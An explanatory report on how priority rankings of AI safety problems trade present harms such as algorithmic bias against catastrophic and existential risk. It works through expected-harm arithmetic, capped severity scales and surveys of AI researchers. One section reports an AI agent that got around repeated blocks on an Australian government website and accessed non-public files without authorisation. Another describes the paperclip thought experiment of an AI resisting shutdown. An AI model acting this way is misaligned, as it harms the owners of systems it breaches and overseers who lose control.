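# How rankings of AI safety problems weigh present harms against catastrophic risk

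## What is being ranked, and why is the order disputed?

AI safety, in the broad sense, is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from harming people. Its problems range from software that already decides which patients get extra care to future systems that people might be unable to switch off. Researchers often split the field into "AI ethics", which covers discrimination, privacy and accountability, and "AI safety" in a narrower sense, which covers dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a continuing struggle between these camps over scarce attention, preparedness and funding.

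Money, computing power and researchers' time are scarce, so somebody has to put the problems in order. A foundation decides which grant applications to fund. A company decides how much computing power to use for checking a model rather than improving it. This report calls whoever makes such a decision a prioritizer, which may be a person, a panel, an institution, or an AI system that someone has asked for a list. Even a prioritizer who cares about every problem ends up ranking them, because an hour that a researcher spends auditing a welfare algorithm cannot also be spent testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command.

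The cases behind the dispute over the order show that its usual name, "present harms versus catastrophic risk", is misleading.

### The kinds of harm

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and unsafe advice. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm, used in hospitals, that referred too few Black patients for care, which could happen without anyone intending it.

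Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, from scams to weapons. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and abuses, lists a 2025 phishing campaign that impersonated Services Australia, the government agency responsible for welfare payments and public health insurance. The attackers reportedly sent more than 270,000 fraudulent emails written with AI tools. The entry is tentative about the use of AI, which is probably right, because criminals sent such emails long before chatbots existed and it is hard to tell how much AI added to the damage.

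Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. One case involves the same Australian agency. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to look into medical spending. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent met repeated blocks on a public website for Medicare statistics, tried other routes, got in, opened non-public files and wrote to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another health agency, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

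The direct damage was small. OpenAI's security team told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The team said a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI did not send this message until 10 September, and sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation.

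The breach fits the definition of loss of control only loosely. The agent went where OpenAI had not authorised it to go, but nobody tried to stop it. The company learned of the incident in mid-August, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. An agent that defeated an attempt to shut it down would be a much stronger case. Smalley and Greig also quote a security executive, Aviv Nahum, who draws an old lesson from such incidents, that a system you want to contain should never be responsible for its own containment. On that view, the remedy is ordinary network isolation, and someone ranking AI safety problems might classify the breach as a cybersecurity problem.

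Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm above a stated high threshold. Thresholds differ between sources, so the phrase means little without a number. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether AI tools for drug discovery could help create toxic agents similar to the nerve agent VX. If someone released such an agent and killed 500 people, that would be a catastrophe under a threshold of 100 deaths but not under one of 10,000.

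Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it around humanity, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition includes all intelligent life originating on Earth. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't make paperclips while it is off, and a reason to acquire every available resource, including human bodies. It could therefore wipe people out without malice. The argument assumes that high intelligence can go with any final goal, and that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as self-preservation. Some philosophers dispute both assumptions.

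### Three distinctions under one name

Setting "present" against "catastrophic" runs together three separate matters: when a harm happens, how large it is, and what causes it.

| Case | When | How large | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health algorithm that refers too few Black patients | Already | Possibly very large in total | Ordinary use of a flawed system |
| Phishing emails in the name of a welfare agency | 2025 | Uncertain | Misuse |
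| Breach of the Medicare portal | June 2026 | Small | Loss of control, in a weak form |
| Attack with a toxic agent that AI helped to design | Possible future | Hundreds of deaths or far more | Misuse |
| Paperclip maximizer | Hypothetical future | Extinction | Loss of control |

The Medicare breach is a loss-of-control harm that has already happened and did little damage. It doesn't fit the usual picture, in which flawed or abused software causes small harms now and uncontrollable machines cause enormous harms later, so one word can't stand for all three columns. Anyone who ranks "loss of control" has to decide whether to count only the damage done so far or to treat incidents as evidence about what more capable agents will do. The breach would rank near the bottom on the first basis and might rank near the top on the second.

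Discrimination at national scale also complicates the division between present harms and catastrophes, because a present harm can affect very many people. In a hypothetical country that screens 40 million patients a year with one algorithm, wrongly denying extra care to one in 200 would affect 200,000 people a year, though no single hospital would notice anything unusual. Silva and Oduro do not say how many people the real case affected, so its size remains open here. They do argue that similar harm reaches Black people in housing, employment and the criminal courts, and that whoever defines "catastrophe" decides whose suffering qualifies. A threshold that counts people seriously harmed over a decade might include this kind of harm, but one that counts deaths in a single event would miss it.

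The cause of a harm is also a separate question from its size. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that whatever damage a rogue AI might do, a negligent or malicious person with AI's help is likely to do much sooner. If this is right, someone who fears mass death above everything else has good reason to fund defences against misuse before research on controlling superintelligence. They would reorder their list without changing their view of how much present harms matter.

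A slogan such as "present harms first" is therefore ambiguous, because people use it for different reasons that lead to different rankings. One person may mean that we should act on what we can observe, another that poor and marginalised people have waited long enough, and a third that the danger lies in companies rather than machines.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate items at all. On this account, most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Ord defines an existential catastrophe this way, as a single decisive event rather than a sum of bad ones. Kasirzadeh's alternative is an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken the institutions that hold a society together,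 until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases work in roughly this way, with individually trivial emissions adding up to a significant total.

The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how interconnected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads along connections, as when one automated trade sets off others. The error then grows because other systems build on the faulty output, or because it returns to where it started and reinforces itself. Past some threshold, the whole system changes state abruptly.

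Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers exploit smart refrigerators and mirrors, and AI-driven networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, citizens censor themselves, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might manage any one of these problems, but in the scenario they reinforce one another.

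If catastrophes can happen this way, a present harm counts twice in the ranking, once for the people it hurts now and once for contributing to a later collapse. Someone worried only about extinction would then have a reason to fund work on disinformation or surveillance. Kasirzadeh presents this as a way to reconcile views that look incompatible, and it seems to remove part of the conflict.

How much it removes is less clear. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment that shows such a path is coherent. It doesn't estimate how likely that path is compared with a sudden takeover, and someone dividing a budget would need that estimate. The argument also raises the priority only of harms that weaken whole systems, and Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk has existential implications. An algorithm that quietly denies care to a minority may not destabilise any system, in which case the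 argument would not raise its rank, even though the harm to patients is just as serious.

### How the dispute became public

People were trying to connect concerns about present harms and catastrophic risk years before most newspapers noticed them. Price and Connelly (2023) write in *Nature and the Machines* that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has aimed to cover both short-term and long-term questions since its launch in 2016. They also cite a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI.

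The tone changed in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. The researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They attributed the harm to the actions of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators for transparency and accountability. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to focus on today's problems instead of science fiction.

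Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has shaped the dispute ever since. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers kept it to one sentence to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks.

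Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published their reply the same day. "Other AI risks are as important, and are much more urgent," they wrote. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they ought to be shutting down their data centres. Since the signatories were not doing so, Lazar and colleagues inferred that they must have believed runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Meanwhile, they argued, AI was already doing harm that governments could reduce at once, and doing so would build the institutions needed to handle later risks. They also suspected the motives of the industry leaders who signed, because those leaders had proposed regulations that would entrench their own power.

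The signatories had committed themselves to little. Their sentence compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with biased algorithms, and it contains no probability or budget. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that misuse, misinformation and disempowerment also needed attention. Some signatories did rank extinction risk against algorithmic bias elsewhere. Silva and Oduro quote Hinton telling a journalist that smarter-than-human machines were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

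Others refused to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk. Price and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and in August Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for talking about present harms as well. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former member of the Biden administration, also endorsed urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future ones. It seems plainly true that people can worry about both, but someone with a fixed budget still has to decide how to divide the money between them.

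Critics still complain that talk of extinction distracts from current harm. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, made a version of this complaint to the BBC in May 2026, as noted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Open confrontation is rare in the research literature, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from both camps and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as confrontational. "Disengaged" may be too strong for some of these, since a paper on medical privacy can leave out superintelligence simply because it is off topic. Still, most researchers set their priorities without arguing for them against the alternative.

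People who dispute the order tend to mix forecasts with value judgments. Lazar and colleagues forecast in 2023 that runaway AI was some way off, which events can confirm or refute. They also judged how much more a harm should count because it is near, and it is hard to see what event could refute that. A funder who ranks the referral algorithm above the runaway agent, or the reverse, relies on both a forecast and a value judgment.

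## How do weights get into a ranking that never states them?

A numerical example makes it easier to tell the forecast from the value judgment. Suppose a prioritizer compares three problems over the next five years. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- Biased decisions by AI systems cause harm equal to 5,000 deaths, for certain.
- An AI-assisted attack has a 2% chance of happening and would kill 1 million people.
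- Loss of control has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people.

### The formula

The prioritizer first multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability to get the expected harm. Biased decisions come to 5,000 expected deaths, the attack to 20,000 and loss of control to 8 million. If a problem has several possible outcomes, such as a small attack and a large one, the prioritizer does this for each and adds the results.

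The second step is to multiply by a weight, which is how much a unit of one kind of harm counts compared with a unit of another. In the totals above, every death has a weight of one. That is also a choice, even though multiplying by one leaves the numbers unchanged.

The figure for biased decisions already contains a weight, because discrimination mostly doesn't kill people and someone had to convert its harm into deaths. In the hypothetical country from the previous section, an algorithm wrongly denies extra care to 200,000 patients a year, or a million over five years. If each denial counts as one two-hundredth of a death, the harm equals 5,000 deaths. If each counts as one-twentieth, it equals 50,000, and biased decisions rank above the attack even though no forecast has changed.

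Some funders publish the rates they use to convert one kind of benefit into another. According to Oehlsen's *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), the grantmaker Open Philanthropy valued a year of healthy life at about three times a doubling of one person's income for a year. Most of the studies behind that choice found that people would pay between half and ten times their annual income for an extra healthy year. Economists have studied this exchange rate for decades, yet it is still uncertain by a factor of 20. Conversions for AI harms are based on much less research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put damage to democracy and privacy on the same scale as deaths, and they acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across these harms.

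The third step is to multiply by the share of the harm that extra work would remove, because a budget buys reductions in harm and a huge problem that nobody can reduce is a poor use of it. The whole formula is:

priority = share of harm removed × sum over all outcomes of (probability × size × weight)

We can also work backwards from a ranking to the weights it implies. Suppose someone accepts the three forecasts, thinks that equal money would remove an equal share of each problem, and still puts biased decisions first. That person must be counting a death from biased decisions more than 1,600 times as heavily as a death from loss of control, because 8 million is 1,600 times 5,000. Few people would endorse that weighting. They are more likely to doubt the 0.1%, or to doubt that money spent on preventing loss of control achieves anything, and both are disagreements about facts.

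### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known version of this formula comes from philanthropy. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed listing all the causes a donor might fund and choosing by potential impact and by how little other philanthropists were investing. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) added tractability, which is how much of a problem a given amount of extra money or work would remove. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving.

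According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the criteria into mathematics in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that version. As 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains, it has three factors:

- Scale, or importance, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
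- Solvability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness is how much one more dollar adds, in proportion, to what people already spend.

The three factors multiplied together give the good done per extra dollar. Scale corresponds to the sum in the formula above, and the other two factors together give the share of harm removed. If a field spends 100 million dollars a year and doubling that would solve 1% of the problem, an extra 10 million would remove roughly 0.1%. In a field that spends only 10 million, the same money doubles spending and removes the full 1%. Neglected problems score well because people usually take the best opportunities first, so each later dollar achieves less.

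Oehlsen treats the three criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate is too difficult. They are easy to misuse if people score them by feel. When nobody works on a problem, it stays severe and still has cheap remedies available, so a careless scorer can count that neglect under all three criteria. 80,000 Hours cites double counting as a reason to prefer the quantified version.

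80,000 Hours also publishes a table of exchange rates, in which cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% counts the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. Biased decisions in the invented example cause 1,000 deaths a year, or 40,000 lost years of healthy life if each death takes away 40. Loss of control therefore outweighs biased decisions by 2,500 to 1 under these rates, which is surprisingly close to the 1,600 to 1 from simply counting deaths. A far larger ratio might have been expected, because 80,000 Hours says it takes a longtermist perspective, meaning that effects on future generations dominate its judgments of scale. It warns that the table is not fully up to date with its thinking and that the trade-offs depend heavily on values.

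### What a five-level scale does to the order

Many prioritizers replace expected deaths with a severity scale, a short set of levels onto which they map deaths, lost money and damaged rights alike. Suppose that no harm scores 1, that 100 to 1 million deaths scores 4, and that anything from 1 million deaths up scores 5. This is a capped scale, because every harm above the top threshold gets the same score, however large it is. (Saeri and colleagues also start their top level at 1 million deaths.)

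Biased decisions are certain to score 4, so their mean is 4.0. The attack has a 2% chance of scoring 5 and otherwise scores 1, so its mean is 1.08. Loss of control has a 0.1% chance of scoring 5 and otherwise scores 1, so its mean is 1.004. These means reverse the order, although the forecasts are the same.

The weights behind these scores are extreme. Extinction is four steps above "no harm" and 5,000 deaths is three, although extinction would kill 1.6 million times as many people. Loss of control would therefore need a 75% chance of happening to match biased decisions, and ranking by mean score would put a 74% chance of human extinction below a certain harm equivalent to 5,000 deaths. Per death or equivalent harm, biased decisions count 1.2 million times as heavily as loss of control.

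The cap causes only part of the problem. The table shows its effect separately from the effect of averaging the scores.

| Method | Biased decisions | Attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 5,000 | 20,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Expected deaths, counting at most 1 million per event | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean score on the five-level scale | 4.0 | 1.08 | 1.004 |

The cap alone moves loss of control from first place to last, which puts the attack first. Biased decisions rank first only when the prioritizer averages the scores as if the steps between levels were equal, although each step multiplies the number of deaths many times over. Adding a sixth level for a billion deaths or more would hardly help, since it would raise the score for loss of control only from 1.004 to 1.005. The prioritizer can fix the problem by converting each level back into a number of deaths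 before averaging. This requires choosing a number for the top level, and that choice determines where extinction ranks.

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone applied such scales to AI. They often use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for frequency with a rating for severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) shows that these grids can give identical ratings to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also finds that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe. People usually picture AI harms this way, with biased decisions happening every day and a takeover happening at most once.

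The error can also favour the rarer harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example about fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, which hides the difference in how often they occur, so the second ranks as the worse risk because each of its spills is larger. But the first leak loses about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the second.

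Governments use capped scales too. The UK scores the impact of national emergencies from 1 to 5, and in the 2023 edition of its register the top level was associated with more than 1,000 deaths, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a future pandemic scenario in which an unknown "disease X" makes up to half the population ill. That scenario scores 5, as does a failure of the drinking water supply.

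A cap makes sense for planning emergency responses, since past a certain size every disaster calls for all of a country's stockpiles and response teams. It makes less sense for dividing a research budget between disasters of very different sizes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* tells engineers that each axis must span the full range of outcomes they consider possible. A scale that stops at 1,000 deaths, or at 1 million, is too short for anyone who considers extinction possible.

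### What an extra 10 million dollars would remove

If we again count plain expected deaths, and 10 million dollars spent on auditing and repairing algorithms would remove 10% of the harm from biased decisions, that spending would prevent the equivalent of 500 deaths. To match it, the same money spent on loss of control would have to prevent 500 of 8 million expected deaths, or 0.00625% of the risk. Work against the attack would have to prevent 2.5% of the attack's expected deaths.

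The 0.00625% is itself a hard forecast to make, though it looks easy to beat and people who put loss of control first often rely on this kind of argument. It means lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 16 million, and no one could observe whether the work had done so, whereas an auditor can count referrals before and after a repair. A safety technique might even raise the risk if it persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

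Funders have known about this problem from the start. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that it seemed extremely difficult to gauge the success of projects aimed at low-probability catastrophes. Oehlsen writes that tractability is typically the hardest criterion to assess, and that many causes fall in a vague middle range.

When people can't estimate a number, they may end up using one set by the form they fill in. The lowest solvability score on the 80,000 Hours scale is zero, which means that doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem. If $10 million doubled the work on loss of control, even a score of zero would imply that the money prevented 800 expected deaths, enough to rank above the audits. If the field already spent $100 million, the same score would imply about 80 deaths prevented, and the audits would rank higher.

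Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the funder now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, partly because problems that look hopeless can become tractable a few years later. That is reasonable, but it moves the largest problems up the list whether or not anyone can solve them. A funder who pays only for measurable results moves those problems down, also without learning anything about them.

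### Other places where weights enter

Several choices that look administrative, such as the time horizon, also set weights. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts, adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The respondents presumably forecast that AI will do more damage later, but choosing which of the two lists to act on is a decision about weights. If the whole 0.1% risk in the invented example fell in the fourth and fifth years, a two-year ranking would count the risk of loss of control as zero.

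The UK register puts risks assessed over different periods on one chart. The government assesses malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3 for likelihood. An accident with the same yearly chance has almost a 10% chance over five years, which scores 4. AI misuse would therefore score lower for likelihood than an AI accident with the same yearly chance.

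Splitting and merging categories can also change the order. If the invented attack is divided into five types, each with a 0.4% chance of killing 1 million people, each type accounts for 4,000 expected deaths and ranks below biased decisions, even though the total danger is the same. 80,000 Hours warns of a related effect, in which a well-chosen narrow problem looks more pressing than a broad one. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. Anyone with a motive could exploit this. Averaging scores also hides the worst risk in a group. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 register, says that officials grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score.

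A minimum threshold gives zero weight to anything below it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked whether solving a research problem would significantly reduce the risk of harm above 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars. Biased decisions can fall below such a threshold because their harm is spread across many cases. A minimum probability can exclude catastrophes instead. The UK government plans for the worst plausible version of each risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes", which could easily include a 0.1% chance of extinction.

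Harms also get no weight if the score doesn't measure them. Under the 2023 method, officials scored seven kinds of impact but recorded disproportionate effects on vulnerable groups only in words, so unfairness as such added nothing to the score. They also focused mainly on effects inside the UK. Counting only the UK's roughly 70 million people would cut the expected toll from loss of control in the invented example from 8 million to 70,000.

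A ranking also depends on the baseline, the situation with which the prioritizer compares the harm. Suppose that without the algorithms, human officials would have made biased decisions with harm equal to 4,000 deaths. One prioritizer attributes all 5,000 to AI, and another attributes only the extra 1,000. Both are defensible, because the first total estimates how much suffering someone could prevent and the second estimates how much AI has added. Expected future effort matters in the same way, because a donor can do less about a problem that companies will fix anyway. Saeri and colleagues asked for severity estimates both under business as usual and with cost-effective precautions, and the estimates were lower with precautions, by different amounts for different risks.

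The last choice is how to combine the scores. Suppose one problem scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another scores 3 and 2. The first ranks higher if the scores are added, but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied. Multiplying is right when the scores are proportional to real quantities. 80,000 Hours adds its scores because they are logarithms, with two points representing a factor of ten, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied ratings of agreement from 1 to 5, so the most important problem can count at most five times as much as the least important, whereas expected deaths in the invented example differ by a factor of 1,600.

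## What do AI researchers say they worry about most?

Two teams have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and their headline results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the other, the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or more. People who prioritize present harms are likely to quote the first figure, and those who prioritize catastrophic risk the second.

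### One question with no list of answers

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team collected the names of 165,226 AI paper authors from an online preprint archive and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The team analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, about 4.3% of the number emailed, and 3,718 respondents answered the question about worries.

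Team members then sorted the answers into 51 categories. The table lists the most common ones and a few others that matter for the dispute over catastrophic risk.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
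| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

AI researchers' worries vary widely, and the most common one appears in only about a tenth of the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come from how people use it. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

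Existential risk's 16th-place ranking depends heavily on how the team drew its categories. It classified "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk. It classified a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests as alignment and control, and a worry about humans eventually losing their power to more capable systems as disempowerment. Anyone counting the researchers who worry most about loss of control would probably want to include all three.

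Existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control together come to at most 8.4%, which would put them in fourth place, just behind misinformation. The true figure could be lower because one answer could carry up to three codes, so the same person may be counted in more than one category. If every answer about existential risk or disempowerment was also coded as alignment and control, the total would be only 4.0%. The true figure is probably closer to 8.4%, because double coding was fairly rare in the four categories about how people use AI. Those add up to 26.8%, only about two points more than the team's count of answers that mention at least one of them.

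Merging works for present harms too, of course. Bias, privacy and inequality together reach up to 12.3%.

The largest categories are also the vaguest. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder of the answers, says that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Few of the people who worried about misuse gave a specific case. One wrote that AI is a powerful tool that could be misused "in the wrong hands", which might mean a fake video or an engineered virus. The 8.4% is an upper limit on worries about loss of control but not on worries about catastrophe, because an unknown share of the "malicious use" answers may concern mass death.

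### Who gave which answer

Women named bias about twice as often as men (8% against 4%), but only 18% of respondents were women. If half had been women and nothing else had changed, about 6% of answers would have named bias, and it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth.

Researchers' main worries also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The team did not define AGI, which usually means an AI system that can do most of what humans can do. About 51% agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

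That difference is unsurprising, since people who think AGI will never exist have little reason to fear losing control of it. But the great majority of those who believe in AGI still named something else, and they were also more likely to say that AI should develop as quickly as possible. Expecting very capable AI doesn't by itself lead researchers to put loss of control first or to want slower development.

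According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk. Industry researchers were somewhat more likely than university researchers to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%).

### Asking for a probability

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers for numerical answers. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The survey is part of a series that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began in 2016.

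The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
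| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In the middle row, people who considered only loss of control gave higher numbers than people who considered all the ways AI advances could cause extinction. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is one of those ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, since respondents like round figures and rarely write 7%. The median moves from one round figure to the next when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. But the mean also rose, from 16.2% to 19.4%, so mentioning loss of control seems to have made the danger more vivid.

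The wording of another pair of questions had a far larger effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites it as an example of how much a question's phrasing can change expert answers.

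The survey also included a question much closer to UCL's, in which 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. Ranked by extreme concern alone, bias came sixth and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals came seventh.

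Grace and colleagues point out that "concern" is ambiguous here. A respondent might have found a scenario very likely, very destructive, or both, and the answers cannot show which. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their expert panel about probability and severity separately.

### The quarrel over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.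 He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He objected that the questions about extinction never specified how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues make the related complaint that asking experts for the probability of one outcome leaves them no room to frame the risk differently.

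Katja Grace, who leads the series, told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She defended the surveys at greater length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid respondents so that people without strong views would also take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit over the mention of extinction. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists are unlikely to explain the result.

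Dietterich's complaint about the built-in assumption seems right for one question, about how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be if they existed. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. The complaint does not hold for the three questions in the table, which contain no such assumption and produced medians at least as high.

His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, activists did not produce the number, but many respondents must have been guessing. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than other graduates did. Grace replies that someone who thought the risk was one in a million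 would type 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That seems plausible for researchers with mathematical training, though nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

Grace thinks the figures are useful mainly for refuting the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and she does not treat them as reliable forecasts. She also concedes that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines different outcomes, and suspects that many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind. A headline that reports the answer as a 5% chance of everyone dying goes beyond what the respondents estimated.

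She in turn criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, which she puts at 4%, and for not reporting any check on whether the people who didn't reply held different views. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents partly selected themselves. The criticism is reasonable, but self-selection would have to be extraordinarily strong for only 3% of respondents to report a worry that most researchers share.

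### How both results can be true

If the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment among 100 researchers is 5%, at least 50 of them answered 5% or more. If 3 of the 100 name existential risk as their greatest worry, then at least 47 give extinction or disempowerment a chance of 5% or more but worry more about something else. These answers don't contradict each other, because the question about worries records only each person's greatest one. An outcome that was everyone's second-greatest worry would score zero on that question, however likely they thought it was.

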